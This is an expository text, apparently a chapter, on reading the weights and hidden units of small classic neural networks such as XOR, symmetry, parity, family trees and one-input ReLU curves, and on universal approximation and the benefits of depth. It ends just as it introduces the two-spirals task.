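The sign reversals and swaps that leave a logistic network's function unchanged are simpler with tanh, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias reverses its activity, and reversing its outgoing weights cancels the effect. Each of the H hidden units in a layer can be reversed independently, which gives 2ᴴ combinations, and the units can be arranged in H! orders. A layer of two therefore has 8 equivalent versions, and a layer of three has 48. Two hidden layers of three units each have 48 × 48, or 2,304. ReLU units don't allow sign reversals, but multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so the number of versions is infinite.

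These symmetries are mostly harmless to someone reading the plots. A swap relabels the hidden units, and a reversal turns a response plot upside down, so an OR unit becomes a NOR unit, active only when both inputs are off. "OR but not AND" then becomes the equivalent "neither NOR nor AND".

The hand-set network with its AND unit and the trained network with its NOR unit differ more seriously. They agree on the four corners, but at (−1, −1) the hand-set network gives 0 and the trained one 0.995, and at (2, 2) the outputs are reversed. The XOR task gives no basis for choosing between them. Larger networks can fit it in still more ways. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* that the number of minima rises rapidly as the network grows. Coetzee and Stonick report in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem* that level points that are not minima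 are far more common still.

### Many explanations of one network

Even when the weights are fixed and known, the explanation may not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They took their criteria from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. Researchers in this field often look first for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what each part computes. Others start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for activities that match its steps.

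One of the networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it that gave perfect answers. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and reading. The search that started from algorithms found 159 acceptable mappings onto the network. The counts increased with network size.

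In the trained network of 1986, the hidden unit's activities for inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0.90, 0.015, 0.015 and 0.00002. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", the unit computes NOR. If we lower the threshold to 0.005, it computes NAND, which is off only when both inputs are on. XOR can be written using either gate, so both readings pass a truth-table comparison.

Changing the hidden unit's activity at (1, 0) rules out the NAND reading. Under that reading, the unit is on at this input, and switching it off should switch the output off too. But forcing the activity from 0.015 down to 0.00002 only moves the output from 0.88 to 0.89. Under the NOR reading, the unit is off at this input, and switching it on should switch the output off. Forcing the activity up to 0.90 does this, dropping the output to 0.002.

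This network also has only one circuit, which is unusual. If we delete any of its five connections, or any combination of them, the network gives the wrong answer for at least one corner. Most trained networks have more units than they need, partly because extra units make training easier. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that XOR took about 245 presentations to learn with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. Six hidden units are more than XOR needs, which leaves room for different subsets of them to compute it.

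Interventions do not always remove the ambiguity, since the 159 mappings had already passed causal tests. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if any function may translate the network's activities into the steps of an algorithm, then under mild conditions every algorithm matches every network perfectly. In its experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights matched almost perfectly. The problem goes away if only linear translations are allowed, but that restriction is justified only when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant quantities linearly.

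Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it. Some explanations also differ only trivially. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding an idle variable to a circuit technically makes a new circuit that is just as faithful. It would be more useful to know whether two explanations are equivalent.

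Later studies of language models have reached different answers to that question. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the task of continuing a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence. They varied only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those connections worked about as well on the other tokens, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to have come from the extraction method rather than from separate mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its circuits were not interchangeable when their behavior was measured. We would need a similar test to know whether a new pair of circuits is interchangeable.

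Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied the exhaustive approach to larger models by restricting it to 12 units at a time, which have 4,096 subsets. The models answered questions that take two steps. For example, to reach the answer "Scar", a model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Overwriting the 12 units' activities with those from the simpler question about the main character usually made the model prefer "Simba". For 3 of the 10 questions that the full group could switch in one model, two subsets with no unit in common could each switch the answer. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in another model and 7 of 8 in a third. Separate subsets were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after looking at some of the results.

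## Reading the weights of the symmetry and family-tree networks

A response plot needs an axis for every input, so it works for few networks larger than the XOR network. A weight diagram works for any number of inputs because it has one mark for each connection.

A Hinton diagram usually gives each hidden unit its own panel, with one square for each incoming weight. The size of each square shows the weight's magnitude. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) draw positive weights in white and negative weights in black. The reader looks for a pattern in the colours and then for the largest squares.

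*Neural Network Visualization* (Wejchert and Tesauro, 1989) presents the bond diagram, which draws the weights on the network's own layout, with longer triangles for larger weights and larger discs for larger thresholds. One example is a single output unit that should come on when more than half of the inputs are on. After training, its triangles are all positive and nearly equal, so every input counts about the same. The large disc shows that several inputs have to be on together to reach the threshold.

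### A detector of mirror symmetry

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six on-off inputs to output 1 when the string reads the same in both directions, as 101101 does. Eight of the 64 possible strings are symmetric. A single unit cannot pick them out, for the same reason it cannot compute XOR. The symmetric strings 000000 and 111111 have the same midpoint as the asymmetric strings 000111 and 111000, with every input at 0.5.

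Two hidden units were enough, and training took 1,208 presentations of each string. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe another network with the same layout, which took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 strings. Its weights are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
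| Hidden unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

The output unit has a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit. In a Hinton diagram, any two squares at equal distances on either side of the middle of a row would have the same size and opposite colours. The row for unit B would look like the row for unit A with the colours swapped.

The opposite weights cancel whenever the two inputs of a pair agree, so a symmetric string contributes nothing to either hidden unit. The hidden units' negative biases then keep them mostly off, and the output unit's positive bias keeps it on.

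The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are almost exactly in the ratio 1:2:4, which prevents mismatches in different pairs from cancelling out. Suppose all the weights had the size 7.2 and kept their signs. The string 110000 would then give unit A a total of 7.2 − 7.2 = 0, and the network would classify it as symmetric. With the trained weights, the total is 14.2 − 3.6 = 10.6. With equal weights, the network would misclassify 12 of the 56 asymmetric strings. With sizes of 1, 2 and 4, no combination of mismatches can cancel, because 4 is more than 1 + 2 and 2 is more than 1.

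The network needs two hidden units because the total can be negative as well as positive. Unit A comes on for large positive totals, and unit B comes on when unit A's total is negative. The hidden biases have to lie between about −2.4 and −0.6 for these weights to work. The next table uses −1.1 for both.

| String | Input total, A | Input total, B | Activity, A | Activity, B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
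| 101101 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 110000 | 10.6 | −10.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 000011 | −10.6 | 10.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 010000 | −3.6 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 110100 | 3.4 | −3.5 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The last string is the closest call, because its three mismatches nearly cancel.

Rumelhart and colleagues write at one point in their chapter that an active hidden unit will "turn on the output unit". This must be a slip, because the chapter's figure shows the output unit with a positive bias and negative weights from the hidden units, so an active hidden unit turns it off. The caption in the other 1986 paper describes this correctly.

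As with parity, the network found a solution that the people who trained it had not thought of. They were surprised that two hidden units were enough, and they considered the result much more elegant than their own ideas. They often found such solutions by giving a network more hidden units than it needed and noticing that it did not use some of them.

The ratio 2:3:4 also works. Mismatches still cannot cancel, and the smallest possible total is again a quarter of the largest weight, although the weights are larger overall. In an informal rerun, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, 20 of 30 runs from different random weights solved the task. Of those, 17 ended with the ratio 1:2:4, though not always with the largest weights on the same pair of inputs, and the other three ended with a different set of sizes. Four of the ten failed runs classified every string as asymmetric,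 which is correct for 56 of the 64 strings. The rerun used inputs of −1 and 1 and a larger step size, so its success rate doesn't carry over directly to the networks of 1986.

### Watching the weights settle

Wejchert and Tesauro animated the bond diagram while a network learned the same symmetry task. The signs of the weights into the hidden units settled early, and their sizes adjusted later. In the run they show, the outermost pair of inputs ended with the largest weights, but they found that this depended on the random starting weights.

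They also drew a trajectory diagram, which shows each hidden unit as a point that moves during training. The unit's six incoming weights are drawn as evenly spaced arrows from a centre, and the point is the sum of the arrows. This reduces six weights to two coordinates, so very different units can land on the same spot. For example, six equal weights cancel and put the point at the centre, just as six zeros would.

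In successful runs, the two points either moved in opposite directions or followed matching paths. Opposite paths lead to a pair like units A and B. Matching paths can end in the same function, because reversing the signs of a logistic unit need not change the network's function. With its signs reversed, unit B has practically the same weights as unit A but a bias of 1.1 instead of −1.1. This difference in bias matters because two identical units would be no better than one.

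In most of the failed runs, one unit followed a normal path and the second went off in a different direction early on. Some of the second unit's weights had the wrong signs, and further training did not correct them. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested starting the units in suitable directions, which requires knowing roughly what the solution looks like.

Their ordinary workstation could animate networks of up to about 30 weights in real time, enough for the symmetry network's 14. They used a faster graphics computer for larger networks, so the limit came from the hardware, not from how many triangles a person can read.

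### Hidden units that count

In the four-input parity network of Rumelhart and colleagues, the number of active hidden units equals the number of inputs that are off. The printed activities also show which units those are:

| Inputs on | Hidden units 1–4 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | 0 |
| 1 | 1011 | 1 |
| 2 | 1010 | 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 1 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0 |

Additional inputs switch off the hidden units in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. The output weights alternate in sign in that order, so they must be negative from units 2 and 1 and positive from units 4 and 3.

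In the chapter's simplified version, every hidden unit has the same weight from every input, so the units differ only in their biases, which determine how many inputs it takes to switch a unit. A Hinton diagram without the biases would show four identical panels, while a bond diagram would show the difference in the sizes of its discs.

Another network in the chapter adds two 2-bit numbers, and one of its solutions has three hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues explain two of them. One is on when the sum is less than two, and the other is on when both numbers are even. They call the conditions for the remaining unit "more complex" and say that it is hard to see from the weights why the network always gives the right answer. But they also print the hidden activities for all 16 pairs of numbers, and the pattern there is simple, since the unit is on exactly when the sum is less than four.

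### Two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 members each. The two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Each fact consists of a person, a relationship such as "has aunt", and the person or people related to the first in that way. The trees and 12 relationships give 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 and kept four for testing.

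The network has 24 inputs for the people and 12 for the relationships, and exactly one input in each group is on. The people inputs feed six hidden units, and the relationship inputs feed another six. These 12 units feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person. The connections have 576 weights in total. When the inputs are "Colin" and "has aunt", two output units should come on, because Colin has two aunts.

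The inputs identify the people but contain no other information about them. "Colin" and "Charlotte" are separate inputs, and nothing marks them as siblings. Any grouping of people in the hidden units must therefore come from the facts used in training.

Hinton drew the weights from the people inputs to their six hidden units, with the English people in the top row of each panel and their Italian counterparts directly below. Unit 1 mainly separates the two rows, so it encodes nationality. Most of the other units have similar weights in both rows, so they ignore nationality. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. Hinton doesn't label units 3, 4 and 5 in this way.

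The squares in the family-tree network's diagram show how a hidden unit responds to each person as well as what its weights are. Only one person is on at a time, so the unit's pre-activation is the weight from that person plus the unit's bias. In the symmetry network, by contrast, one has to add up several squares to find a unit's response to a string.

None of the six units for the first person encodes that person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He suggests that the network doesn't need this information because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always a woman. One of the six hidden units for relationships encodes only the sex of the answer.

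Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. It answered all four test questions correctly in one run and three of the four in the other. Eight answers are a small sample, but a method that relied on direct correlations between the two people would do badly on these questions, because the person in each one had appeared in training only with other answers. The network also had a slight tendency to activate the correct person's counterpart in the other family. This fits the reading of the diagram, in which most units treat counterparts alike.

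The names of the units are still based mainly on how their weights look. Hinton did not change unit 2's activity and check whether the answer moved to another generation. That test would show whether the rest of the network uses the unit as its name suggests.

He also made the diagram easier to read by shrinking each weight by 0.2% after every update, a procedure known as weight decay. A weight stays large only if training keeps restoring its size. When the two effects balance, the size of the weight is proportional to the slope of the error, as Plaut and Hinton explain, so large squares mark the connections that do the most to reduce the error. Without weight decay, the network reached a negligible error after 573 sweeps. Hinton ran it for 1,500 sweeps with weight decay to get the weights in the diagram.

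Weight decay can also make one feature appear in the diagram as two similar units with half-sized weights. It favours a small sum of squared weights, and two weights of w/2 have a sum of squares of w²/2, half that of a single weight w.

### Measurements in place of names

Many networks take measurements as inputs, and these are harder to sort into groups than the members of a family. In an example by Plaut and Hinton, the inputs are the energy of an artificial sound in six frequency bands at nine moments. The network has 24 hidden units and classifies a noisy tone as steady or as rising at the beginning. It was right 97.8% of the time. Plaut and Hinton believe this is close to the best possible, because the noise sometimes makes a rising tone look exactly like a steady one.

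The squares in each panel are arranged in the same 6 × 9 grid as the inputs. In the units that favour the answer "rising", the strong weights are concentrated around the place where the rise would occur, so the purpose of these units as a group is fairly clear. But each unit responds to several combinations of pitch and starting time, and several units respond to each combination, so names for individual units would be less accurate than "generation" or "nationality" are for units in the family-tree network.

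Gorman and Sejnowski trained their 1988 sonar network to distinguish a metal cylinder's echo from a rock's. Its 60 inputs each gave the energy in one frequency band. A reader can label every square with its band, but the bands don't fall into obvious groups as the English and Italian people do. To name a hidden unit, the reader has to summarize a pattern of positive and negative weights across many bands, and another reader could reasonably summarize it differently.

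### Where the squares stop helping

Hinton drew only the weights that come directly from labelled inputs. In a diagram of the central layer, a square would stand for a weight from "unit 2" instead of from "Colin". To interpret it, the reader would have to trust that "generation" is the right name for unit 2, and would have no name for units 3, 4 and 5. With every further layer, the labels depend on more such guesses, and a unit may also respond to several unrelated features.

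One solution is to provide labels from the start. Craven and Shavlik, whose 1992 survey compares the main techniques for drawing networks, also describe networks built from a set of approximately correct rules, which determine the layout and the starting weights. They found these networks easier to interpret than conventional ones because of their relation to the rules. The approach works only if someone already knows roughly how to solve the problem.

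Rumelhart and colleagues warn that hidden units are often hard to interpret when a network has more of them than the task requires. This problem affects even the first layer. *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* describes a network that reads English words aloud. Bullinaria deliberately gave it 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needed. Removing any single unit had very little effect, so even a perfect description of one unit would explain little of the network's behaviour.

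Looking at all 300 units together did not solve the problem. When Bullinaria grouped words by how similar their hidden activities were, "pint" was grouped with "tint", although the network pronounced both correctly. He points out that such groupings treat all hidden units alike, while the output weights make some much more important than others.

The same applies to single weights. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, note that a large weight into a hidden unit hardly matters if the unit's own output weight is small. They therefore multiply the two weights along each path from input to output and use the product to set the width of the drawn connection. They used a related measure to find the four least important hidden units in a network that classified points in a brain scan. Removing these units reduced the computation needed to run the network by 15% and changed the result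 by only about 0.5%, which is good evidence that the measure had picked the right units.

A weight's effect also depends on the values of its input. A weight of 5 on an input that averages 0.01 typically adds 0.05 to a unit's total, while a weight of 0.5 on an input that averages 1 adds ten times as much. Tzeng and Ma recognize this problem, but they write that they divide each weight by the input's average. By their reasoning, they should multiply instead, because dividing would make the first weight look a thousand times as important as the second.

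A large weight affects few examples if its input is rarely on. Tzeng and Ma trained a spam filter on 400 emails, with inputs for particular words and phrases. If a word occurred in only one of those emails, even a very large weight on it would not affect the other 399. But the weight could still decide how the filter classifies that one email, so its importance depends on which emails the reader cares about. The family-tree network largely avoids this problem because each person is the first person named in about four of the 104 facts on average.

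The spam filter has 82 inputs and 100 hidden units, so 8,200 connections run into the hidden layer alone. Tzeng and Ma acknowledge that this clutters the drawing. They drop the connections and arrange only the inputs on a panel, sizing each by importance and ordering them by how common each word is in spam. The words "free" and "need" stand out, but the panel no longer shows how the network combines them.

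The Neon Perceptron, a sculpture-like machine from the Australian National University, displays the signals on the connections instead of the weights. Visitors draw a pattern on a 2 × 2 grid, and the network's two hidden units and three output units classify it as a row, a column or a diagonal. Each of the 14 connections is a flexible LED whose colour shows the signal's sign and brightness its strength. A connection with a large weight stays dark when its input is off, so the lights show which weights matter for the current pattern. Visitors have to draw each pattern to see how the network responds to it.

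## One-input networks as curves assembled from bends

If a network has only one input and one output, a single graph can show its response to every input. With one hidden layer and an output unit that passes on its pre-activation unchanged, the network computes

y = v₁f(w₁x + b₁) + v₂f(w₂x + b₂) + … + c

Each term is a hidden unit's activity multiplied by its output weight v. It depends only on x, so we can draw it as a separate curve beneath the graph of y. Unlike a response plot, this curve shows how much the unit raises or lowers the output at each x. At any x, y is the sum of the heights of all the curves plus the constant c.

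The contribution of a ReLU unit is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a slanted straight line on the other. As x passes this point from left to right, the slope of the network's curve changes by v|w|. The slope changes nowhere else, so the curve is a chain of straight pieces with a bend for each unit. (With two inputs, the bends become lines that divide the plane into regions.)

### A triangle from three units

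The network

y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

draws a triangle that stands on the interval from 0 to 2 and has a peak of 1.

| x | ReLU(x) | −2ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit starts the curve rising with slope 1. At x = 1 the second unit subtracts 2 from the slope, so the curve falls. At x = 2 the third unit adds 1, which makes the curve level again.

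None of the three contributions looks like a triangle, and all of them keep growing in magnitude to the right. At x = 100 they are 100, −198 and 98, which add up to zero. The slope changes add up to zero (1 − 2 + 1), so the curve is level beyond the last bend. The slope changes multiplied by their positions also add up to zero (1×0 − 2×1 + 1×2), so the curve's height there is zero.

Changing the second unit's output weight from −2 to −3 breaks the first condition. The bends stay at 0, 1 and 2 and the peak is still 1, but after the peak the curve falls with slope −2, reaches −1 at x = 2, and keeps falling with slope −1 from there.

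Changing the second unit's bias from −1 to −1.5 breaks only the second condition. The middle bend moves to x = 1.5, where the curve now peaks at 1.5. It falls to 1 at x = 2 and stays there. The slopes are the same as before, yet the output has changed at every x above 1. To move the peak to 1.5 and still return to zero at 2, two output weights have to change as well:

y = ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1.5) + 3ReLU(x − 2)

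### A bump from two steps

Logistic units level off on both sides, so their contributions are easier to keep apart. Take

h₁ = σ(20x − 10), h₂ = σ(20x − 30), y = h₁ − h₂

The first unit steps up around x = 0.5. The second steps up around x = 1.5, and its output weight of −1 turns this into a step down.

| x | h₁ | −h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
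| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | −0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

If we change the second unit's bias from −30 to −20, the right-hand wall moves from 1.5 to 1 and the bump becomes half as wide. The output still returns to zero, unlike in the triangle. With a bias of −12, the two walls are only 0.1 apart. Each unit's output takes an input range of about 0.22 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, so the walls overlap and the bump reaches only 0.46. A bump this narrow needs steeper units to reach full height.

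Lowering the first unit's incoming weight from 20 to 5 makes its step gentler but also shifts it to the right, because the middle of the step is at −b/w, which moves from 0.5 to 2. The output now steps down at 1.5 before it climbs back, so the bump becomes a dip, about −0.81 at its lowest. To make the bump's left-hand wall gentler without moving it, the bias also has to change from −10 to −2.5.

### Approximating any continuous function

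Two papers from 1989 proved that a single hidden layer is enough to come as close as we like to any continuous function. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered any continuous activation function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Given a continuous function F of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero, some finite sum

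G(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from F by less than ε at every such x. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar theorem for activation functions that never decrease and run from 0 to 1, whether or not they are continuous. This includes the step function. ReLU isn't covered directly, because it has no upper limit. But ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, and Hornik and colleagues list the ramp among their examples. Replacing each ramp by two ReLU units extends the result to ReLU networks.

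With one input, bumps make the theorem easy to believe. We can approximate x² between 0 and 1 by cutting the interval into 100 equal strips and giving each a bump as high as x² at the strip's midpoint. The falling wall of each bump coincides with the rising wall of the next, so the two merge into one small step, leaving 99 steps plus an output bias for the height of the first strip. The largest error is just under 0.01, at x = 1, where the last bump is 0.990 high. Logistic walls slope, but this matters little because the output on a wall lies between two neighbouring heights, which are nearly equal. The same argument works for any continuous function, because we can make its variation within each strip as small as we like by narrowing the strips.

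Cybenko's own proof is by contradiction and doesn't build a network. It assumes that networks cannot approximate every continuous function. By a standard theorem, there is then a way to spread positive and negative amounts over the cube of inputs, not zero everywhere, so that every possible unit's activity, weighted by these amounts, totals zero. As units are made steeper they approach steps, so the amounts on one side of any flat boundary also total zero. Subtracting one step from another gives the same result for the strip between two parallel boundaries. Combinations of strips approximate sine and cosine waves, so the weighted total of every wave is zero too. Only amounts that are zero everywhere have this property, so the initial assumption is false.

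The theorem doesn't say how many units a given function needs, and the answer depends heavily on the activation function. Five ReLU units can match the accuracy of the 99 steps:

y = 0.2ReLU(x) + 0.4[ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.8)]

This curve touches x² at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and is at most 0.01 too high between those points. It needs fewer units because slanted pieces follow a smooth curve better than flat ones. The curve is this accurate only between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the network gives 2.8 instead of 4.

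With more inputs, the strips become boxes, and dividing each of ten inputs into ten parts makes ten billion boxes. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". But Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed that n units can bring the average squared error down to the order of 1/n for functions whose Fourier transform meets a certain condition, roughly that they don't oscillate too fast. A typical error therefore falls tenfold with a hundred times as many units. This rate is the same for any number of inputs, but the constant in front of it depends on the function and can be large.

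The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find suitable weights. Hornik and colleagues write that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units or targets that the inputs don't fully determine. Poor starting weights can cause inadequate learning. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) compares networks trained from standard starting weights with others trained from "spiky" ones. Five well-placed units can closely follow a quadratic function, but on one such function the paper's shallow networks had an average test loss of 3.6 from the standard start and 151 from the spiky one.

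### Where training puts the bends

Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, plot a one-input ReLU network that they fitted to sample points. A green circle marks each bend in the fitted curve. A second plot shows each hidden unit as a point. The point's direction from the centre gives the position of the unit's bend and the side on which the unit is active. Its distance from the centre gives the size of the unit's contribution, and its colour gives the contribution's sign.

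For the triangle, the second plot would add little, since three bends mean three units. In a trained network, several units can bend at nearly the same place and look like a single unit. Williams and colleagues found that this happens systematically in what they call the adaptive regime. The bends move during training and gather at certain sample points, where the network's error is large and opposite in sign to the error at neighbouring points. The finished curve is nearly straight between those points.

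In the kernel regime, the bends hardly move and training mainly changes the output weights. With very many units and suitable starting weights, the result is a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the samples with as little overall curvature as possible. Each unit then bends the curve only slightly, so no single unit produces a visible feature.

The relative sizes of the starting weights in the two layers help determine which regime occurs. The bends move easily when the output weights start large compared with the incoming ones, because the hidden units then receive strong error signals, and the bends stay almost where they began when the output weights start comparatively small.

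A network can also differ from the triangle by containing a pair of units that nearly cancel, though how often this happens depends on the network. For example, the contributions 5ReLU(x − 1) and −4.5ReLU(x − 1) add up to 0.5ReLU(x − 1), so the network's curve bends only slightly at x = 1 although both contributions are steep. In the second plot of Williams and colleagues, such a pair would appear as two points of opposite colours in the same direction from the centre. The error depends only on the sum, so ordinary gradient descent does nothing in particular to remove the pair, although weight decay would shrink it.

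The other difference is that a unit can be inactive at every sample. Suppose all the samples lie below x = 3 and a unit computes ReLU(x − 5). It outputs zero at every sample, so deleting it wouldn't change the fit, but it still changes the curve beyond x = 5. Training can't correct this because, in the equations of Williams and colleagues, a unit moves only in response to errors at samples where it is active. In the networks it plotted, Jane Street gave the flat side of ReLU a slope of 0.02 because small ReLU networks easily get stuck during training. The slope lets some error signal through at every input.

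### Folding a curve

A single hidden layer of n ReLU units can make at most n bends, and therefore at most n + 1 straight pieces. *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* (2020) builds a row of 2k triangles from 4k + 1 units, one for each of the 2k peaks and 2k + 1 low points. Networks with more layers can make more bends than they have units.

The standard example is the tent function

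g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

for x between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that its outputs also lie between 0 and 1, so the output of one tent can serve as the input to the next. Applying the tent twice takes two layers of two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − ½)
h₃ = ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂), h₄ = ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂ − ½)
y = 2h₃ − 4h₄

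| x | h₁ | h₂ | 2h₃ | −4h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output now has two peaks and four straight pieces. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, describes each further tent as a fold, which reflects the part of the graph above ½ down across the line at ½ and then doubles the height of everything. Every piece that ran from 0 to 1 becomes two, so k tents make 2ᵏ pieces from 2k units. With k = 10, twenty units in ten layers make 1,024 pieces, while twenty units in one layer could make at most 21.

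Telgarsky turns the difference into a classification task, with evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The ten-layer tent network classifies 1,024 such points perfectly. He shows by counting that any curve of 21 pieces gets at least 314 of them wrong, because it can't cross ½ often enough. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), he extends the result to other kinds of unit and to comparisons between deeper networks. Both papers concern functions that he built to oscillate rapidly, so they don't establish that ordinary tasks need depth.

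Adding layers doesn't guarantee more pieces either. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) also considers a tent of half the height, ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − ½). Its output never exceeds ½, and it returns inputs up to ½ unchanged, so ten copies in a row compute the same two-piece curve as one. Trained networks may not benefit from depth even when the target is a zigzag. On a sawtooth function, *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* reports average test losses of 157 for its shallow networks and 148 for its deep ones, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

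Composition also changes what a unit's plot can show. In the table, the contributions of h₃ and h₄ still add up to the output, but each is now a triangle rather than a line with one bend. The first-layer units no longer have fixed contributions, so no single curve drawn beneath the graph could show the effect of h₂. Raising h₂ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.08 at x = 0.625 and lowers it by 0.08 at x = 0.875, because the second layer's tent slopes down at the first point and up at the second.

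Changing one number can also alter the graph in many places. In the ten-layer network, the bias of −½ in the last layer produces 512 bends. Changing it to −0.6 raises every peak from 1 to 1.2 and about half of the low points from 0 to 0.4.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trains a ReLU network with several layers and about 100 parameters to reproduce a one-input function with sudden jumps, then plots every unit's value against the input x. He writes that the way the final value emerges "looks very complicated". Training again from a different random start gave a different network. He concludes that training typically finds computations that happen to work rather than mechanisms anyone could explain.

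The plots alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the ten-layer tent network, one of the last two hidden units has 256 peaks when plotted against x, yet the network repeats a single fold ten times. To see the fold, we have to plot each layer's result against the previous layer's result, which gives the same two-piece tent in all ten graphs.

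## The two-spirals network of 1988, layer by layer

In a network with two inputs, every unit's response can be plotted on a page, however many layers come before it. In the late 1980s Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed a two-input task hard enough to need several layers. The network receives the coordinates of a point and has to tell which of two interleaved spirals the point lies on.

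*Two Spirals*, a benchmark file that Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University maintained, includes Wieland's program. For each whole number i from 0 to 96, the first spiral has a point at

x = r sin θ, y = r cos θ, where θ = πi/16 and r = 6.5(104 − i)/104

and the second spiral has one at (−x, −y). Each spiral winds three times around the centre, from a radius of 6.5 in to 0.5. The target is 1 for the 97 points of the first spiral and 0 for the 97 points of the second.

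The vertical line through the centre passes through 14 of these points, at heights −6.5, −5.5 and so on up to 6.5, and the targets along it alternate between 0 and 1. The output therefore has to switch 13 times along this line, whereas a single unit can switch only once along any line.

### Three hidden layers and their shortcuts

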